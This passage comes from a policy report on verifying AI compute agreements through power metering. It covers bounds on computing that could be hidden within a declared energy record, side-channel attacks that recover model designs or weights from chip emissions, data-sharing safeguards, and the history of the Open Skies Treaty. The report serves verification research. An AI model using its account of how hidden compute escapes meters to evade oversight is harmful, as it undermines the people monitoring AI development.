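| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 picojoules |

A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. None of these three energy figures would look odd to an observer, so a host could carry out 3.9 × 10²⁷ operations, report 2.3 × 10²⁷, and have an energy record that fitted the report. That uncertainty would be acceptable to an observer who only wants to know whether a rival's new model took ten times as much computing as its last one, but it would be too wide for checking a precise figure.

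The chips' counters could narrow the estimated range. Pedersen and colleagues estimate utilisation by multiplying the share of time that a chip's matrix circuits are busy by its clock speed as a fraction of the maximum. In controlled tests, this estimate was accurate to within two percentage points after a correction for known rounding effects. At the example site, that would give a range of about 3.0 to 3.3 × 10²⁷ operations. The observer would again have to trust readings from the operator's machines.

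Honest declarations can also be badly wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 GPUs whose software reported 54% utilisation. The counters showed 26%, and the engineers found that the software had miscounted the model's operations.

An agreement would also have to say which operations count. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer counts 10²⁵ operations for a run in which the chips carried out 1.5 × 10²⁵. The filler arithmetic that Meta uses to smooth its power draw widens the gap further, because it uses energy and adds operations without training anything.

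### Why an operation has no fixed energy cost

A chip uses energy mainly when its transistors switch, and the number that switch for one operation depends on the number format. A computer can represent a number with 32 binary digits (bits) or, less precisely, with 16 or 8, and shorter numbers need smaller circuits. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a 13.5-fold difference in energy per operation between the most and least efficient formats on NVIDIA's A100. The format can also change how much energy the same task takes. On the newer GB200, *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports about 40% better energy efficiency for large 32-bit matrix multiplications when the chip builds the answer out of 16-bit calculations.

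A chip's power draw also depends on the data it processes, because multiplying random numbers switches more transistors than multiplying zeros. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) found that a chip drew less than 200 watts when fed zeros and reached its 350-watt limit when fed random numbers. On the A100, the data alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.9.

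Voltage is the third influence. Switching energy grows with the square of the voltage, and a chip changes its voltage along with its clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock on their machines, so they estimated this effect from the physics. By their estimate, an operation uses about 1.5 times as much energy at 10% above the normal voltage as at 10% below it.

On a single A100, the measured energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, even without the effect of voltage. Ordinary training would stay within a much smaller part of that range, but the meter can't be used to tell which part.

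Better software also changes the conversion from energy to computing. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) studied matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's B200, which slows its clock to stay within a power limit of about 1,000 watts. In one standard program, 18% of the energy went on moving data. Their improved version moved less data, used 5.6% less energy for the same calculation and finished about 5% sooner. Both versions draw the same power at the limit, so a meter would not show the improvement.

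Liu and colleagues can predict the energy a calculation uses on the B200 with an average error of 0.7%, provided they have a full count of the chip's operations and data movements. An observer would have to infer that count from the energy, and many different counts fit the same energy reading.

### The most computing a meter could miss

Kimpson and colleagues quantify this ambiguity as β, the largest amount of hidden computing consistent with the energy record, as a fraction of capacity. Capacity is the amount of computing the machine could do in the same period at its peak rate in the declared number format. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the observer can confirm in some other way that the declared work took place in its declared format.

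Two limits apply to hidden work. It needs energy that the observer would accept as part of the declared run, and it needs machine time that the declared run leaves free. β is whichever limit is lower:

β = min [ h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b, γ × (1 − h) ]

In this formula, h is the declared utilisation. r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible amounts of energy used by a declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest plausible amount used by a hidden one. The term b allows for uncertainty about power that does no computing, such as the chip's idle draw, and γ is the speed of the fastest format relative to the declared one.

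For an A100 whose operator declares 16-bit work, the measured energies are 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules, b is 0.26, and γ is 2. The observer's worst case is a utilisation of 42%. The energy limit is then 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26, or about 1.16, and the time limit is 2 × 0.58, also 1.16. The result can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as the 16-bit operations that define its capacity.

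The worst case lies close to ordinary practice. At the example site's utilisation of 40%, the same numbers give 1.11.

This is an upper bound, and nobody has shown that a real program could reach all the extremes at once. Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that used the same energy, one honest and one with extra work. The largest hidden load that passed the energy test was 41% of capacity. The worst case for a meter combined with a check on the number format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

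### Checks that lower the bound

Further information lowers β. The table shows the bound as each check or assumption is added to those above it, and converts the bound into operations for the example site, which can perform about 7.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days.

| What the observer knows or assumes | β | At the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10²⁷ operations |
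| Energy cost of the declared work, from running it again under known conditions | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as real AI calculations did in tests | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10²⁶ |
| The chips are already warmed up and in use throughout | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |

The second row is the biggest practical obstacle, because the observer would have to run the declared work again on its own accelerators and measure the energy. Four A100s agreed with one another to within 2 or 3%, but a different model of chip would agree less well. The observer would also need the operator's code and data, so Scher and Thiergart would rerun the work in a data centre that both sides trust. Unless the observer knows the clock speed at which the original chips ran, β stays at about 1 and the rerun adds almost nothing. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of determining the clock speed is ready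 for use, although an antenna beside the rack might one day do it.

The third row depends on the judgement that a cheat would want useful results. The operations that used the least energy in the experiment multiplied zeros, which achieves nothing. When Kimpson and colleagues measured part of a real language model instead, each operation used about five times as much energy, and the bound fell accordingly. But they tested only two versions of that calculation, and other useful work might use less energy.

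In the last row, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the chip's overhead power. A trusted sensor measuring only that power would halve the bound to about 0.03. At a whole data centre, cooling and power conversion would add uncertainties that the single-chip experiment did not include.

The A100 dates from 2020, and the example site would use much newer accelerators. Those chips offer more number formats, down to 4 bits on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which changes how much energy hidden work would use and how fast it could run. Nobody has repeated the measurements on them, or worked out how to extend the formula from one chip to a site where the operator decides which machine does what. The conversions in the table therefore give only a rough sense of scale, and the bound for a modern site could be higher or lower.

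Even the tightest bound, 5.9% of capacity, would leave enough computing to train a substantial model. At the example site, that is 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, about 15% of the declared run and 46 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Scher and Thiergart suggest accounting for the chips' time instead. The operator would show what the accelerators were doing hour by hour, using reruns, signature checks or other evidence, until too little unexplained time remained for a forbidden run. The example site has 864 million accelerator-hours over 90 days. At 40% utilisation, a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 28 million of them, so the operator would have to account for roughly 97% of the total to rule one out.

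## What shared power data would give away

An observer would use power readings to check what the host has declared. The operator's competitors would want the same readings, and a government that received them could pass them to its own companies. How much a competitor would learn depends on how often the meter takes a reading and how close it is to the chips.

### From monthly totals to several readings a second

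A monthly total shows roughly how large a site is and how fast it is growing. The example site uses 720 gigawatt-hours in a 30-day month, and a new hall with 100,000 more accelerators would add 180 once they were all busy. A competitor could still misread the total, because inference usually draws less power than training. A drop might mean that the operator had removed machines or switched them from training to serving customers.

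Hourly readings would reveal much more about the business. Maksimov, in *Information Is Power*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that the power used for inference rises in busy hours and falls in quiet ones. A training run continues day and night. At a site that did both, the size of the daily swing would show roughly how many machines were serving customers, and a swing that grew from week to week would suggest growing demand. Investors in a listed company would otherwise have to wait for its quarterly results to learn that.

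Hourly readings would also show a large run's start, its end and many of its failures. If a crash cut the example site to a quarter of its normal draw for twenty minutes, the average for that hour would fall from 1,000 to 750 megawatts. A competitor that counted such dips could judge how reliable the operator's hardware was, though some dips have other causes. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at an Oracle data centre where software cut the site's power draw by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs while the grid was under stress.

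With several readings a second, a competitor could measure how long each training step takes, which is a clue to the model's size. The example site achieves 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, so a one-second step takes 4 × 10²⁰ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training on each token, or fragment of text, takes about six operations for every adjustable number in the model. The count of adjustable numbers multiplied by the tokens per step should therefore be about 6.7 × 10¹⁹. A model with 5 trillion adjustable numbers and 13 million tokens per step would fit, and so would a model half that size with twice as many tokens per step.

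The competitor could not tell which of these was right, and the calculation also needs the utilisation, which the meter does not measure. Kimpson and colleagues add that the cadence depends on the network, the hardware and how the operator divides work among the chips. Fast readings would be more useful for following one run. A sudden change of cadence would suggest that the engineers had altered something, and a long slowdown would suggest trouble with the hardware. The share of each step that the chips spend waiting would give a rough idea of how good the operator's network and software were.

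### What researchers have recovered from single chips

A record of a single chip's power use can reveal details of the model running on it. In a side-channel attack, the attacker works out what a machine is doing from its power use, heat or radio emissions. The attacker may want the model's design, meaning the number, type and size of its layers (the stages that data pass through in turn). The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, are more valuable, because anyone with both the design and the weights has the model.

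Attackers have succeeded in working out the designs of neural networks. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) recovered the structure of networks from a GPU's magnetic emissions without putting any software on the machine. In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues used only about seven power and temperature readings a second from one NVIDIA A40. Their imagined attacker rents part of a shared chip and uses its ordinary monitoring tool to spy on another customer. From two minutes of readings, their program correctly placed a language model in one of four families 89% of the time on average. In the two families with several members, it then told the members apart without error. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes another attack that identified model families from the power traces of cloud GPUs.

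*Energon* shows that a low reading rate is not enough to protect a design if the readings come from a single chip. But the program only had to choose among eight published models, each of which the researchers had recorded 100 times, and a new frontier model would not be on such a list. NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that customers with more sensitive work should switch this monitoring off.

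*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not need a list of known models. It picks up faint radio signals from a graphics card, whose strength varies with the card's memory traffic, which in turn follows the layers of the model. With an antenna up to six metres away, sometimes behind a wall, the attack identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy and the layers' settings with 94.0%. The tests covered five consumer graphics cards, all running finished models. A power feed would not carry these radio signals, but a measuring box inside a hall could conceal an antenna, so the host would want to examine any instrument the observer brought in.

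Weights are far harder to steal. *BarraCUDA* (2023) reported recovering them from NVIDIA's Jetson chips, small processors used in devices such as robots. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to the matrix circuits that large models rely on. That test used a probe directly above a Jetson's exposed silicon and a network of only two layers. They also used an antenna to record a powerful graphics card from a metre away, through glass, while it ran a language model with about a billion weights. With two million recordings, they could narrow down a weight from 5,106 candidates if they already knew its seven neighbours. They say that the distant attack is not yet practical and that metal shielding would stop it.

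Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, then simulated such attacks under ideal conditions. The measurements contained no noise, and the attacker wanted only a copy that performed about as well as the original. The attacker needed 5,000 recordings for a network with eight layers and 20,000 for one with eleven. Even 200,000 were not enough for one with 21 layers. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million recordings.

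Qaiss and colleagues give two main reasons why a model's weights are hard to recover from power recordings. Computers round their results, so adding a small number to a large running total may leave the total unchanged. Several guesses at a weight then fit equally well. The data also become less varied as they pass through the layers, which gives the attacker less to compare. By contrast, the same kind of attack on a standard encryption method needed fewer than ten recordings.

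All these researchers attacked one chip at a time, and none recovered a design or weights from a whole site's power draw. A boundary meter at the example site would measure the combined draw of 400,000 accelerators, and at two readings a second, each reading would average over a great many layers. A much faster meter might be riskier, because attackers overcome noise by averaging many recordings of the same calculation, and a 90-day run with one step a second repeats nearly the same cycle 7.8 million times. The site's electrical equipment would smooth out most of the fast changes. The observer doesn't need those changes, so an agreement could cap the meter at a few readings a second.

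Compromise is harder with chip probes. Gargiulo and Kulp could still recognise training from thinned-out recordings, but even these held about 39,000 readings a second from a single chip. A host would have good reason to insist that such recordings never leave the building.

### How secret the readings are now

Many people in the host country already know how much electricity a data centre uses. An operator tells the utility its peak demand before the site is connected, and the utility then meters its consumption. According to ARI's *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure*, utilities and grid operators can track a site's total load but cannot tell how much goes to computing or cooling. Some utilities hold much finer data, like the year of measurements that Dominion's engineers used to trace the swings on their line in Virginia. Utilities may know less about power that a site generates itself.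 According to ARI, flights commissioned by civil society groups revealed that xAI had run gas turbines without permits at its Colossus site in Tennessee.

Companies publish very little about their data centres' power use. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of thirteen major operators of AI data centres, which found that only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres separately from the rest of the business. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that companies regard such details as proprietary. In the best-known legal dispute over a data centre's meter readings, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court in 2021 to keep a newspaper from obtaining figures on Google's water use, which the company considered a trade secret. The city released the figures after a settlement in 2022.

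The US government is only beginning to collect this kind of information. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, launched a voluntary pilot survey of 196 data centre operators in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area. The survey covers energy sources, electricity use, servers and cooling. After Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wrote to ask what more the agency planned, its head promised a second survey and said the answers would help shape a compulsory national one. Maksimov points out that no law requires the agency to follow through. She wants Congress to make reporting compulsory and to require AI data centres to report training and inference separately. A competitor would learn more from that split than from any other item on her list, although she suggests that the EIA anonymise and combine the figures before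 publishing them.

Grid operators also want data from data centres, to help keep the grid reliable. The first action NERC urged in its alert of 4 May 2026 was for grid companies to collect detailed information on computing loads and write this into their connection requirements. The alert does not oblige data centres to supply the information, because NERC's reliability standards apply to the companies that own, run or use the transmission system, not to their customers. After a disturbance, investigators often have to rely on recordings made near a data centre because it has no suitable recorder of its own.

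The European Union has gone further. Tanner and colleagues explain that its energy efficiency directive requires large data centres to report indicators such as their total energy and water consumption. These figures are annual, and a 2024 implementing regulation keeps those for individual sites confidential, so the public sees only combined totals. Lawyers also read the EU's AI Act as requiring developers of general-purpose models to report a model's known or estimated energy use to the EU's AI Office. An official with that figure could estimate the size of a training run about as well as a foreign observer with an electricity meter could.

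Monthly totals would therefore reveal little new about an operator, since its utility already has them and outsiders can estimate them from the size of the buildings and the grid connection. Hourly demand and the length of a training step are less widely known. A utility that has such readings is usually a domestic company with a duty to keep its customer's data confidential, but a rival government would have no such duty unless the agreement created one.

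### Missile telemetry under START I and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union had to settle a similar question about missile tests. A missile's telemetry covers its acceleration, eng ​ines and stage separation, so a rival that receives this data can estimate how much weight the missile can carry and how many warheads it can release.

START I required nearly full sharing. Each side had to give the other its broadcasts and recordings, along with information that helped to interpret them, and with limited exceptions it could not encrypt or jam the readings. The treaty's limits depended on this data. They capped the total weight that each side's missiles could carry (throw-weight) and counted a set number of warheads for each type of missile.

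New START, in force from 2011 until February 2026, made the exchange largely symbolic. Each side shared readings from the same number of launches, at most five a year, and could choose which of its launches to share and encrypt the rest. The treaty did not limit throw-weight, and inspectors checked warhead numbers on the missiles themselves, so none of its limits depended on telemetry. Russia also had more to lose from a full exchange, because it was developing new missiles while the United States was mostly test-firing old ones.

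Both of these reasons would apply to power data. Without a limit on training, the host could argue, as Russia did, that no rule depended on detailed readings. The country with more large training runs would also give away more than it received. But letting the host choose what to share, as New START did, would not work for detecting unannounced runs, because the host would share data only from periods when it had nothing to hide.

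### Ways to share less

The simplest limit is a delay. Kimpson and colleagues' line tracker works just as well on old recordings, so waiting would not reduce the observer's accuracy. With a 90-day delay, the example run would be over before the observer could ask about it, but a two-week delay would leave eleven weeks of the run. A delay protects information about customer demand quite well, because competitors and investors want it fresh, but the length of a training step could stay valuable for longer. To let the observer detect any edits made during the delay, the meter could immediately send a digital fingerprint of each day's data, a short code that would no longer match if the data changed.

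Less frequent readings make the tracker much less reliable, and even one a second is not enough. An observer with hourly data could still see a steady load start and stop, but might not be able to tell a training run from a large batch of inference.

The operator could remove information that the tracker does not use instead of taking fewer readings. The tracker's score depends only on how far a line stands out from its surroundings, so subtracting a recording's average or multiplying all its readings by the same number would not change the score. Doing both, with a random multiplier for each recording, would hide the site's size and its customers' daily pattern of use without weakening detection. But the observer could no longer check the energy total or judge how much of the site a run occupied.

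The host could also release only the tracker's score, one number every five minutes. The rule that adds up evidence over a day works from these scores alone, and the length of a training step would stay secret. This would lead to more false alarms, because an observer who did not know a line's frequency could not check it against a list of the site's known harmless lines.

A neutral body could receive all the power data and report only its findings. ARI proposes that a third party anonymise energy data before publication. That suits national statistics but not arms control, where the observer has to know which site it is checking. An international body could instead identify the site to the observer and withhold the readings. Detection would then depend on the skill of the body's analysts. The host would have to trust them to keep its secrets, and the observer would have to trust their judgement.

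Two reports describe ways to reduce the need for that trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the observer's representative study the data in a controlled room, under the host's supervision, and take away only what they can remember. An AI agent might one day do the job and pass on only its conclusion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes analyzing secret data on computers that both sides trust, or on chips that keep the data hidden even from their operators.

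The most restrictive option is an instrument that displays only "consistent" or "not consistent" with the declaration. Nuclear arms control specialists have designed similar devices, called information barriers, which measure a warhead but show the inspector only a red or green light. The closest equivalent for AI is Kimpson's monitor, which checks a chip's current against its declared work. It reduces each five-second window of about a million readings to 25 numbers and then to one score, so the raw trace could stay inside the instrument.

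When the reference recording is good, giving observers only a plain verdict barely reduces detection. When the recording is bad, the monitor can fail silently, and a plain verdict would hide one of the few clues. In one of Kimpson's tests, a faulty reference raised the alarm threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. Only an observer with access to the numbers would have reason to ask why the threshold was so high.

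Spot checks could make up for some of this. The boundary meter could store its full record on site under both sides' seals, and after each month ended the observer could pick one day at random for a neutral body to examine. Picking the day earlier would let the operator pause a run for it. A run that lasted all month would be in progress on the chosen day, and in the simulation a day of readings was enough to catch most disguised runs. The operator would expose only about 3% of its detailed record. However, the observer might learn of a run up to a month late, and a ten-day run would have only a one-in-three chance of including the chosen day.

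## How the Open Skies Treaty worked and why it shrank

An observer who could not get power readings, or did not trust them, might ask to look from the air instead. The fullest precedent is the Treaty on Open Skies, under which 34 countries let one another photograph their territory from unarmed aircraft. Members made more than 1,500 flights before the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

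### From Eisenhower's offer to a treaty

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, so that neither need fear a surprise attack. Neither country had satellites yet. Soviet leaders replied that the flights would legalise espionage (Congressional Research Service, *The Open Skies Treaty*). *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004) describes two further objections from the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin. He said that both countries were large enough to hide whatever they liked, and that the offer left out forces stationed abroad, which favoured the United States because it had the larger network of foreign bases.

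The Soviet Union complained for thirty years that such inspections were espionage. At a conference in Stockholm in 1984–86, a Soviet negotiator still called them "a legalized means of collecting intelligence data". Moscow agreed to aerial inspections of military exercises only 20 days before the conference closed. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea, partly to test Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness, and this time invited all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

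When talks opened in 1990, the Soviet Union wanted to close large areas to the flights for national security reasons. It soon gave the other countries a strong reason to insist on full access by moving more than 55,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns out of the area covered by a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, shortly before that treaty was signed. Inspectors had no right to follow them, and most of the countries involved had no satellites. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, the Soviet negotiators accepted flights over the whole country, provided that the country being overflown could insist on using its own aircraft.

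Ministers signed the treaty in March 1992, but it did not enter into force until 1 January 2002 because Russia was slow to ratify it. Spitzer (2019), in *Cooperative transparency*, attributes the delay to the Russian military's fear of espionage and, even more, to a deadlock between parliament and President Yeltsin. Governments made nearly 400 trial flights in the meantime, some of which produced useful information about Russian equipment moved east of the Urals.

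### One flight, from notice to photographs

Each member had to accept a yearly quota of flights and could make no more than that number itself. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 or fewer for everyone else. Any two members had the right to make the same number of flights over each other. The members settled the details each year in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, which meets at the Vienna headquarters of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

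The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) gives the rules for each flight. An American flight over Russia would have gone as follows:

1. At least 72 hours before its team arrived, the United States notified Russia and all the other members. The notice gave the arrival time, the crew's names and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route.
2. Russia replied within 24 hours and could choose to provide the aircraft. If the Americans brought their own, Russian officials could inspect it and its sensors on arrival.
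3. The American team then handed over its flight plan, which could include any point in Russia. Russia had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, but no change could put a place out of reach. If the two sides had not agreed after eight hours, the Americans could call off the flight without using up any of their quota.
4. The aircraft took off at least 24 hours after the team had submitted the plan. It carried two Russian monitors, an interpreter and a further monitor for each sensor station. It had to follow the agreed route and could not circle over a site or cross the same point twice.
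5. The flight had to end within 96 hours of the team's arrival.
6. The recordings stayed on board until the flight was over, and the two sides then sealed them together. Russia was entitled to a copy, and any other member could buy one.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the host got three days' notice of a flight so that it could suspend sensitive exercises, but only one day's notice of the route, which was too little time to hide a large force. Spitzer notes that a day was enough to cover sensitive equipment. The flights therefore worked best for observing things too big to hide or move in a day.

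### Why the members limited the sensors

The treaty allowed four kinds of sensor and limited the ground resolution of each. Ground resolution is the smallest distance at which two objects still appear separate, so a smaller figure means a sharper picture.

| Sensor | Sharpest resolution allowed | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Photographic cameras | 30 cm | Recognising vehicles, aircraft and buildings by day |
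| Video cameras | 30 cm | The same, with a live picture on board |
| Infrared scanner | 50 cm | Showing heat, by day or night |
| Radar | 3 m | Finding large structures and ships through cloud or darkness |

The limits were a compromise between the observer's interests and the host's. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, an analyst can pick out a tank but not the antenna on it, so the observer could count major weapons without learning how they worked.

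A camera records finer detail the lower it flies, so the treaty's limit on resolution was applied as a minimum height for each camera. Before a member could use a new type of aircraft, experts from any other member could help test its sensors over targets painted with black and white bars. During flights, the officials on board then only had to check that the aircraft stayed above the certified minimum height.

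Joint inspection also guarded against hidden instruments. The treaty banned equipment for intercepting radio signals, but an aircraft with a legal camera might also have carried an illegal receiver. For further protection, a suspicious host could insist on supplying the aircraft itself. All sensors had to be commercially available to every member, so that technically advanced countries could not keep the best ones to themselves.

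In practice the members relied on cameras. Graef reports in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that neither the infrared scanner nor the radar was in use in 2021. Germany had fitted its new aircraft with an infrared camera, but the members had not yet agreed on how to certify it.

Opening the whole territory mattered as much as the choice of sensors, because a closed zone would have been the obvious place to hide things. Two exceptions later caused trouble. A host could object to a route because of weather or flight safety, though not because a base was secret, and aircraft had to stay at least 10 kilometres from the border of any country outside the treaty.

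### What the members did with their flights

The members made their 1,000th flight in August 2013 (OSCE, *1,000th Open Skies Treaty flight*, 2013). By May 2020 they had made 1,517, according to 16 retired commanders and defence ministers in a statement organised by the European Leadership Network, a security think tank.

NATO countries agreed not to fly over one another and used up most of the flights that Russia and Belarus had to accept. Russia made 42 flights a year over NATO countries, including seven over the United States in 2017. A single flight could photograph 30 to 50 military sites. Governments used the pictures to prepare for inspections on the ground, to watch the storage and destruction of chemical weapons, and to monitor nuclear missile bases. After Russia suspended its participation in the conventional forces treaty in 2007, the flights gave other members another way to observe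 its army.

The flights continued during the Ukraine crisis of 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the US Air Force had flown 17 missions so far that year, three of them over Crimea and eastern Ukraine in response to Russian military action. According to Spitzer, flights over Crimea ended when Russia annexed it in March. Russia invited the other members to include Crimea in their flights over Russia, but they declined because accepting would have implied that Crimea was Russian. Ukraine, which had not flown over Russia before 2014, began joining other countries' missions there in 2015.

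### Kaliningrad, Georgia and a refused flight

One long dispute began with the 10-kilometre rule. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. From 2010 it refused to let aircraft fly within 10 kilometres of its border with them, arguing that neither had joined the treaty. All the other members still considered the regions part of Georgia, which was a member. Spitzer judges that observers lost little, because a wide-angle camera flown high enough can photograph well beyond 10 kilometres. But Georgia saw a threat to its territorial integrity, and from 2012 it refused all flights with Russian participation.

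The commission decides by consensus, so a quarrel between two members could stop everyone else's flights. A dispute between Georgia and Russia prevented agreement on the 2018 quotas, and no regular flights took place that year. An earlier dispute between Greece and Turkey over whether Cyprus could join had paralysed the commission for a year and a half.

Flights over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania, caused a more serious dispute. In 2014 Russia limited them to 500 kilometres, although the treaty allowed 5,500 kilometres for a flight starting from the airfield near Moscow. Russia said a long Polish flight had endangered civil aviation, and that 500 kilometres was enough to photograph up to 98% of the exclave. Spitzer thinks that much coverage is possible only from high altitude in almost cloudless weather, but he accepts that one flight in good conditions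 could photograph most known military sites.

The United States retaliated in 2017 by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and ending overnight stops at two air bases, and Russia then closed some of its airfields to American flights. In its public reports, the State Department had expressed concern about Russia's conduct for years before it first formally found a violation in 2018. Davis (2021), in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, notes that Russia allowed a flight of 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad in February 2020, possibly to influence the American debate about leaving.

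In 2019 Russia refused to let a joint American and Canadian flight pass over a military exercise. It cited flight safety and offered another time, which the United States rejected. A week's delay matters more for observing an exercise, which may be over by then, than a base, which will usually still be there. A host that can postpone a flight on safety grounds can therefore keep an observer away from an event without closing any territory.

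### The quarrel over digital cameras

The treaty's drafters had assumed that aircraft would carry film. Members began serious work on switching to digital cameras in 2006. The United States was among the strongest supporters, but Russia was the first to present a digital system for certification, in 2013. A Moscow company had built the system from forty small cameras, using sensor chips and lenses sold for consumer cameras.

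Some US agencies suspected that the digital system could collect more than film cameras, and Washington took eight months to sign the certificate. Supporters argued that a resolution of 30 centimetres meant the same in either medium. The agencies were right that the switch added something, because digital images could also be in colour and were easier to process by computer. Any member could get the same benefit by buying its own digital cameras.

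According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the argument returned in 2016, when Russia asked to use digital sensors on another aircraft, and again in 2018, when the United States signed the certificate for a new Russian aircraft two weeks after everyone else. By then Russia had modern aircraft and digital cameras, while the two American aircraft dated from the 1960s and technical failures had cut several of their missions short. So part of the American unease was about falling behind in a system that was supposed to treat everyone equally.

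### Two withdrawals

In May 2020 the Trump administration gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russian violations. It also claimed that Moscow had "weaponized" the treaty by using flights to target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe, as The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) reports. Ten NATO members and two partner countries issued a joint statement regretting the decision, although they shared the concerns about Russia's conduct. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November.

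The rule that any member could obtain the photographs now became a problem for Russia. America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass the pictures to Washington, but Russia could no longer fly over the United States. Moscow demanded written guarantees that the remaining members would not share the data and would allow flights over American bases on their territory. On 22 December it gave them until 1 January 2021 to agree. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum but offered further talks in the commission.

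For a few months Russia suggested that it might stay if the United States returned. The Biden administration had told allies that rejoining while Russia was violating the treaty would send the wrong message, and in May 2021 it decided not to rejoin. President Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*), and Russia's membership ended on 18 December.

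The treaty is still in force. The OSCE's web page *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, about the body that runs the treaty, lists 32 members and describes monthly meetings and an annual review of quotas. But 28 of those members belong to NATO, whose countries had agreed not to fly over one another. Belarus estimates that the two departures cut the area open to flights by 80%.

Belarus, the one remaining member closely allied with Russia, cannot take part in practice. A Belarusian diplomat told the treaty's review conference in Vienna in October 2025 that the country has no observation aircraft or trained staff of its own, according to the state news agency BelTA (*MFA*, 2025). The diplomat said Belarus had asked Germany and Romania about leasing an aircraft, and they had replied that no such discussion was possible in the current circumstances.

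### Did aircraft add anything to satellites?

The flights gave the United States and Russia little new information. Both had reconnaissance satellites that could photograph the same bases without permission, and the Congressional Research Service reported in 2000 that most observers expected neither country to learn much. The best commercial satellites also improved, from a resolution of about 60 centimetres in 2004 to the 30 centimetres the treaty allowed by 2019.

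The strongest technical argument for the flights is that both sides could trust the pictures. A government accused on the basis of another country's satellite image can say the image was altered. Open Skies planes used tested cameras and carried the host's officials, and experts from both sides supervised the processing and copying of the pictures. Spitzer reports that commercial satellite image providers acknowledged they could not match this level of authenticity. A government could therefore use the pictures in a dispute without first proving they were real.

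Aircraft could also fly beneath clouds that would block a satellite's view. Russia's cameras could operate from as low as 1,130 metres and the American ones from 2,150 metres, though very low cloud could still spoil a mission. Infrared might have offered another advantage for observing buildings full of hot machines. The treaty allowed infrared images with a resolution as fine as 50 centimetres, compared with about 60 metres for heat images from the civilian Landsat satellites, but the members did not bring infrared into regular use.

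Countries without satellites gained the most. Germany could rent Sweden's aircraft for about €50,000 a flight, or roughly €1,000 to €1,700 for each site photographed, not counting the salaries of its own team. A single commercial satellite image ordered at short notice could cost several thousand dollars. Small states could also choose their own routes instead of depending on what a larger ally was willing to show them. These benefits would matter little in an agreement between the United States and China, since both have reconnaissance satellites.

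Other supporters cared less about the photographs than about the political signal. The American arms control expert Michael Krepon, whom Spitzer quotes, said the treaty had always been more about symbolism than about collecting data. A government that let a rival's aircraft fly over its most sensitive bases showed that it was willing to be watched, and both sides' crews and officials had to work together for days at a time. But once Russia and the United States began restricting each other's flights, every refusal became further evidence of bad faith.

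Despite these benefits, the cost was a concern. The US Congress approved $222 million for two new aircraft shortly before the withdrawal, and Russia had spent a similar sum on modernisation. As early as 1992, some senators had doubted that the information would be worth the money, and the Senate suggested flying fewer missions than the quota allowed.

The risk to security is harder to judge. In 1989 American defence and intelligence officials estimated that one Warsaw Pact flight a week, with enough notice, would not endanger sensitive programmes. The Trump administration's complaint about infrastructure implied a greater risk, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that satellites had made the flights redundant. If Russia's satellites could already photograph American power stations and ports, Moscow would have learned little more from a camera with 30-centimetre resolution on a supervised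 aircraft.

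## What an overflight of an AI campus would show

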